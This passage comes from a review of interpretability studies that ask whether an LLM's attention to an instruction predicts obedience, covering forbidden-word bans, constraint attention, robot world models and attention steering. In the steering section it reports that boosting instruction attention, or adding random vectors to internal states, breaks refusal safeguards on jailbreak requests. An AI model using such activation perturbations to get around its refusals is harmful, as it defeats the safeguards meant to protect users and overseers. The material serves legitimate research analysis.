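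In the revised version, the pattern appears in 89.6% of the 624 failures and 92.6% of the 1,876 successes. By these figures, the model failed on about 24% of prompts with the pattern and 32% of prompts without it, so the supposed warning sign is, if anything, weakly associated with success. The amounts of attention also hardly differ. At high pressure, the forbidden word received a weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both.

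Successes also have the pattern, which isn't surprising. The forbidden word comes after "Do not", so a head that enforces the ban may be able to read the prohibition from the word's own vector, as in the earlier example "Do not mention the price".

Measures closer to the output do separate failures from successes. The table gives the average contributions to the forbidden word's logit in the last layer for prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8.

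| Source of the contribution | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Feed-forward network | +12.4 | +9.7 |

Together, the attention heads push against the forbidden word even when the model fails to obey the ban, but less strongly than when it succeeds. The feed-forward network's contribution differs more between failures and successes. Without the ban, contributions were nearly identical for both groups of prompts.

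Rana also used activation patching on 250 prompts. In the run with the ban, Rana replaced the residual stream at the position just before the answer with the one from the run without the ban. In successes, patching after layer 26, the second-to-last layer, raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, so the late residual stream carried the ban's effect. In failures, patching lowered the probability, by up to 0.15 after layer 24, so on average the ban had made the word more likely in the failures that Rana patched. Replacing a single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10 in either group.

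These results partly follow from how Rana defines failure. In a failure, the forbidden word gets a high score, so some component must have raised that score or failed to lower it. Rana acknowledges that this accounts for some of the gap. The patching effect after the last layer, +0.38 in successes, gives no evidence about mechanism, because replacing the final state restores the probability that the word had without the ban.

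The choice of prompts also matters. Rana took equal numbers from five ranges of pressure, so the patched failures include many where the word was unlikely to begin with. In failures on such prompts, the ban nearly always raised the word's probability. Among all 624 failures, the ban raised it in only 27.2%, compared with 12.8% of successes.

Besides lacking the base rate, Rana's first version left the chat template out of the prompts, and its patching code reused a stored state that earlier patches had changed. In that version, restoring late-layer states made the forbidden word more likely overall, which Rana took as proof that these layers caused violations. After the correction, the effect goes in opposite directions for the two outcomes.

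The revised study is good evidence that this particular attention pattern doesn't explain failure, but weaker evidence that attention has no role. The pattern comes from weights averaged over layers, and averaging could hide a few heads that do differ. Rana doesn't account for value vectors, check whether the weights depend on what the instruction means, or trace where the prohibition is stored. Rana tests the fourth premise, that a head's output affects the answer, only for whole layers.

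### More attention in failed runs

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, report the opposite of what the reasoning study found. They asked each model to solve problems it had already solved, this time under constraints taken from the length, keywords, style, method and structure of its own earlier solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems on average, but GLM-Z1-32B solved only 64.9%.

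Longer prompts explain little of the drop in accuracy when constraints are added to maths problems. Six models solved between 86.5% and 91.3% of the problems with constraints, but between 92.6% and 97.9% when the researchers padded the problems to the same length without adding constraints.

On maths problems, seven models attended more to the constraints in failed runs than in successful ones during most steps, and the gap widened toward the end of the response. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to constraints may interfere with reasoning.

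A run counts as failed here if its solution is wrong, even if it met every constraint. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up 40, 36 and 46 crabs in at least 18 sentences, with clear headings and without the word "metal". It met these constraints and worked out all three numbers, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. In a separate test with between 1 and 16 required keywords, models included the keywords over 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Many of the failed runs in the attention comparison may therefore have obeyed their constraints. If so, the extra attention is consistent with the idea that attention helps models obey constraints but makes them somewhat worse at the task.

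Their score also differs from constraint attention. For each head, they find T, the smallest set of tokens that together receive at least half of the attention. With S for the set of constraint tokens and N for the number of tokens in the context, the head's score is

(|T ∩ S| / |T|) / (|S| / N)

They average this over all heads in the last four layers. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens are as common in T as in the whole context.

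Counting tokens instead of adding up their weights keeps a sink from dominating the total, but makes the score very sensitive to the sink's share of attention. Suppose constraints make up 10% of the context. If the sink gets 0.51 of a head's attention, T contains only the sink and the score is 0. If the sink's share falls to 0.45 and one constraint token has a weight of 0.06, T contains both and the score is 5. So failed runs could score higher because fewer of their heads are idle, even if the constraints' share of each head's non-sink attention is unchanged.

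The score also grows with the length of the text. If T stays the same while N doubles, the score doubles, so some of the rise toward the end comes from the added length alone. This would widen the gap between the groups if failed runs had longer contexts.

Dividing by |S| / N adjusts for the number of constraint tokens, but it doesn't test the first premise, since the constraints might attract attention because they are at the end of the prompt. The comparison also doesn't check the other four premises. It doesn't show that the attention caused the wrong answers, since a model that has made a mistake might attend more to the constraints afterwards.

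### Attention to a scrambled message

Attention can also follow wording that has no usable meaning. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave the small model Qwen3.5-4B tasks that required a command-line tool they had altered to always return an error. Once the model had made at least five attempts and its uncertainty had risen, they added one of five messages to the conversation and recorded whether the model gave up.

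The table lists the messages by the attention they received. "Reassuring" messages told the model that the problem wasn't its fault and that it could stop. The attention figures are averages over 36 tasks, and the behaviour figures come from 50.

| Message | Words | Attention | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
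| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, words shuffled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The shuffled message received the most attention, but the model gave up no more often than without a message. The unshuffled message had a much larger effect on behaviour, though it received less attention.

Santana and Vico explain the ranking by lexical surprise, meaning that unusual wording attracts attention. Length explains the ranking of the four coherent messages equally well. The attention figures must be totals for the whole message, because 24 words at 0.25 each would add up to far more than 1, and such totals tend to grow with length. Only the comparison between the shuffled message and its original controls for length, because both have the same words. It shows that word order affects attention, and surprise is a plausible reason.

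The study doesn't directly test obedience. Its messages offered advice or permission rather than commands, and the technical ones didn't mention stopping, so continuing to try the tool wasn't disobedient.

The result does count against the first premise, because the shuffled message drew heavy attention without any coherent content for the model to act on. It also complicates the earlier suggestion to remove a sink's contribution by replacing an instruction with unrelated text and subtracting the attention that text receives. With shuffled words as the replacement, the reassuring message would score 0.427 − 0.548, or about −0.12, as if it repelled attention, so the replacement should be ordinary, coherent text.

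The other four premises remain unresolved. The researchers measured attention in only one of the model's eight full-attention layers. The model's other 24 layers use linear attention, which could carry information from the message without appearing in these figures.

### Robots that encode an instruction without following it

In some robot models, the attention mass on the instruction can't show, even in principle, whether the robot obeys it. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which predict both how a scene will look and how the robot should move. In the type it examines, the image tokens read the instruction through cross-attention, a separate step in which they attend only to the text. The weights on the text should therefore sum to 1 whether or not the robot does what the text asks.

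These robots often repeat the action they learned for a familiar scene. On LIBERO-CF, a simulated test that pairs such scenes with new instructions, the model OpenWAM carried out the new instruction in 5.1% of attempts and the old training task in 80.9%.

The new instruction had still left a trace in the model. To isolate it, Ji and colleagues showed the model the same scene with an instruction to pick up object A and then with one to pick up object B. Write x_A,B for the state of object B's image tokens under the instruction to pick up A, and likewise for the other combinations. The part that depends on the instruction is

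I = ½ [(x_A,A − x_A,B) − (x_B,A − x_B,B)]

The objects' appearance and the model's habitual preference are the same under both instructions, so they cancel. Adding 32 times this vector to the image tokens of the instructed object raised OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%.

They conclude that a learned habit outweighs a weak instruction signal. In one layer of OpenWAM, the part that depended on the instruction (I) had a length of 3.4, and the part that didn't had a length of 26.1. This comparison exaggerates the strength of the habit, because the 26.1 also includes differences in how the objects look. Training the model to make the instructed object easier to identify from its image tokens provides better evidence. After that training, the length of I rose to 14.1 while the length of the other part fell only to 22.9, and success on the full test rose from 5.1% to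 65.1%.

This result bears on the last two premises. Information from the instruction can reach the right part of the model and still be too weak to determine the action, and by then it is held at the image tokens rather than the instruction tokens. The experiments don't address the first three premises, because they don't compare individual heads' attention weights or value vectors. Results from a robot that moves objects may also generalize poorly to chat models, in which instructions and other text share the same attention.

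### Raising attention on purpose

Against these mixed results stand experiments that raise attention to the instruction and then measure obedience. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* compares two such methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its own method, InstABoost, adds a constant B to the scores of all instruction tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer. This multiplies their part of the softmax by M = e^B, so an instruction attention mass of m becomes

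m′ = Mm / (Mm + 1 − m)

Spotlight, an earlier method, chooses the size of the increase separately for each head and position. If the mass is below a target ψ, it multiplies the instruction's part by ψ / m, which gives

m′ = ψ / (ψ + 1 − m)

This formula gives a new mass somewhat below the target. The table shows each method's effect on three heads, with M = 10 and ψ = 0.30.

| Original mass | After InstABoost | After Spotlight |
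|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.231 |
| 0.050 | 0.345 | 0.240 |
| 0.400 | 0.870 | 0.400 |

InstABoost strengthens heads that already attend to the instruction and barely changes the others. Spotlight raises heads that put little attention on the instruction to nearly the same level, including heads that may have nothing to do with instructions.

The next table gives the share of responses that met the goal of each task.

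| Type of task | Instruction only | Spotlight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express an emotion | 69.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adopt an AI persona | 86.0% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Jailbreak | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Answer questions | 62.5% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoid toxic language | 64.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

The gains in expressing emotions are large and well outside the margins of error. InstABoost's gain on personas is smaller, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Neither method improved question answering or reduced toxic language.

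The jailbreak result is weak evidence that attention matters. In these tasks, success means getting the model to answer requests that it would normally refuse. The researchers also tried adding a random vector to the model's internal states, which succeeded in 82.5% of cases. Disturbing the model may be enough to break its refusals, whether or not it attends more to the instruction.

Too much steering can also keep a model from answering the question. With a Spotlight target of 0.4, the model had to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?" It described its sadness and never discussed art, because more attention to the instruction leaves less for the question.

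Sinks also affect steering, because the InstABoost formula starts the boosted span at the first position of the prompt, where the main sink usually is. Suppose a head gives 0.60 to the sink, 0.08 to the instruction and 0.32 to the rest, and the multiplier M is 10. If the sink counts as part of the instruction, the new weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If it doesn't, they are 0.35, 0.47 and 0.19. In the first case, the instruction gains little weight, and the method works mainly by reducing attention to the rest of the prompt.

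The gains on emotions show that the instruction's tokens hold information that can change the answer, which supports the last two premises for all the heads together. They don't show how that information reaches the answer. InstABoost changes attention at every later position, so more of the information may reach the answer indirectly, through the tokens of the user's question. The experiments don't show whether heads in the unsteered model select the instruction by its content, or measure the lengths or directions of the value vectors.

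### Why steering can work when attention doesn't explain failures

Steering experiments test what happens when attention is changed, while comparisons of failures and successes measure whether attention differs between unaltered runs. Steering can have a strong effect even if attention doesn't differ between those runs.

Natural variation in attention to an instruction may be too small to predict obedience. Suppose that an instruction would lower a forbidden word's logit by 20 if it had all the attention, and that its effect is proportional to its weight. Raising the weight from 0.011 to 0.012 would then lower the logit by only 0.02. InstABoost with M = 10 would raise a weight of 0.011 to 0.100, which would lower the logit by a further 1.8 and cut the word's odds to about a sixth. Prompts also differ in how likely they make the word. A word with a probability of 90% has log-odds 2.2 higher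 than one with a probability of 50%, and a difference that large would be far larger than the effect of natural variation in attention.

Attention to an instruction may also rise when the instruction is harder to obey. Suppose a model obeys when ten times the attention mass on the instruction exceeds the pressure to disobey. On an easy prompt, the mass is 0.10 and the pressure is 0.5, so the model obeys. On a hard prompt, the mass is 0.20 and the pressure is 3, so it fails. The model attends twice as much to the instruction when it fails, but raising the mass to 0.35 on the hard prompt would make it obey. Comparing the two runs would suggest that attention is harmful, even though more attention always helps in this example.

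Steering attention toward an instruction could also improve obedience without making the model use the instruction's content more. Because steering takes attention away from everything else, it weakens the influence of any text that pushes toward the wrong answer. To test this, researchers could take the same amount of attention away from the rest of the prompt and give it to a token with a value vector of zero. If obedience improves just as much, the instruction's own contribution didn't cause the improvement.

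The studies also cover different kinds of instructions. Steering most clearly helps with instructions to express an emotion, which nearly every word of the reply can help carry out. A ban on "Paris" matters at the point where the model would otherwise write the word. Boosting attention to the whole instruction would also boost attention to "Paris", and it is unknown whether that would strengthen the ban or make the model more likely to write the word. Rana's prompts would be a good way to test this.

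Comparing repeated answers to the same prompt would remove many of the differences between easy and hard cases. This wouldn't work for Rana's one-word answers, because the same prompt produces the same attention weights before the first word in every attempt. In longer answers, the weights start to differ once the sampled words do. Researchers could check whether attention to the instruction falls before the model breaks it, then restore the missing attention at that step and see whether the model obeys. If they kept the increase within the range that occurs naturally, the test would show whether failed runs lose enough attention to cause the failure.
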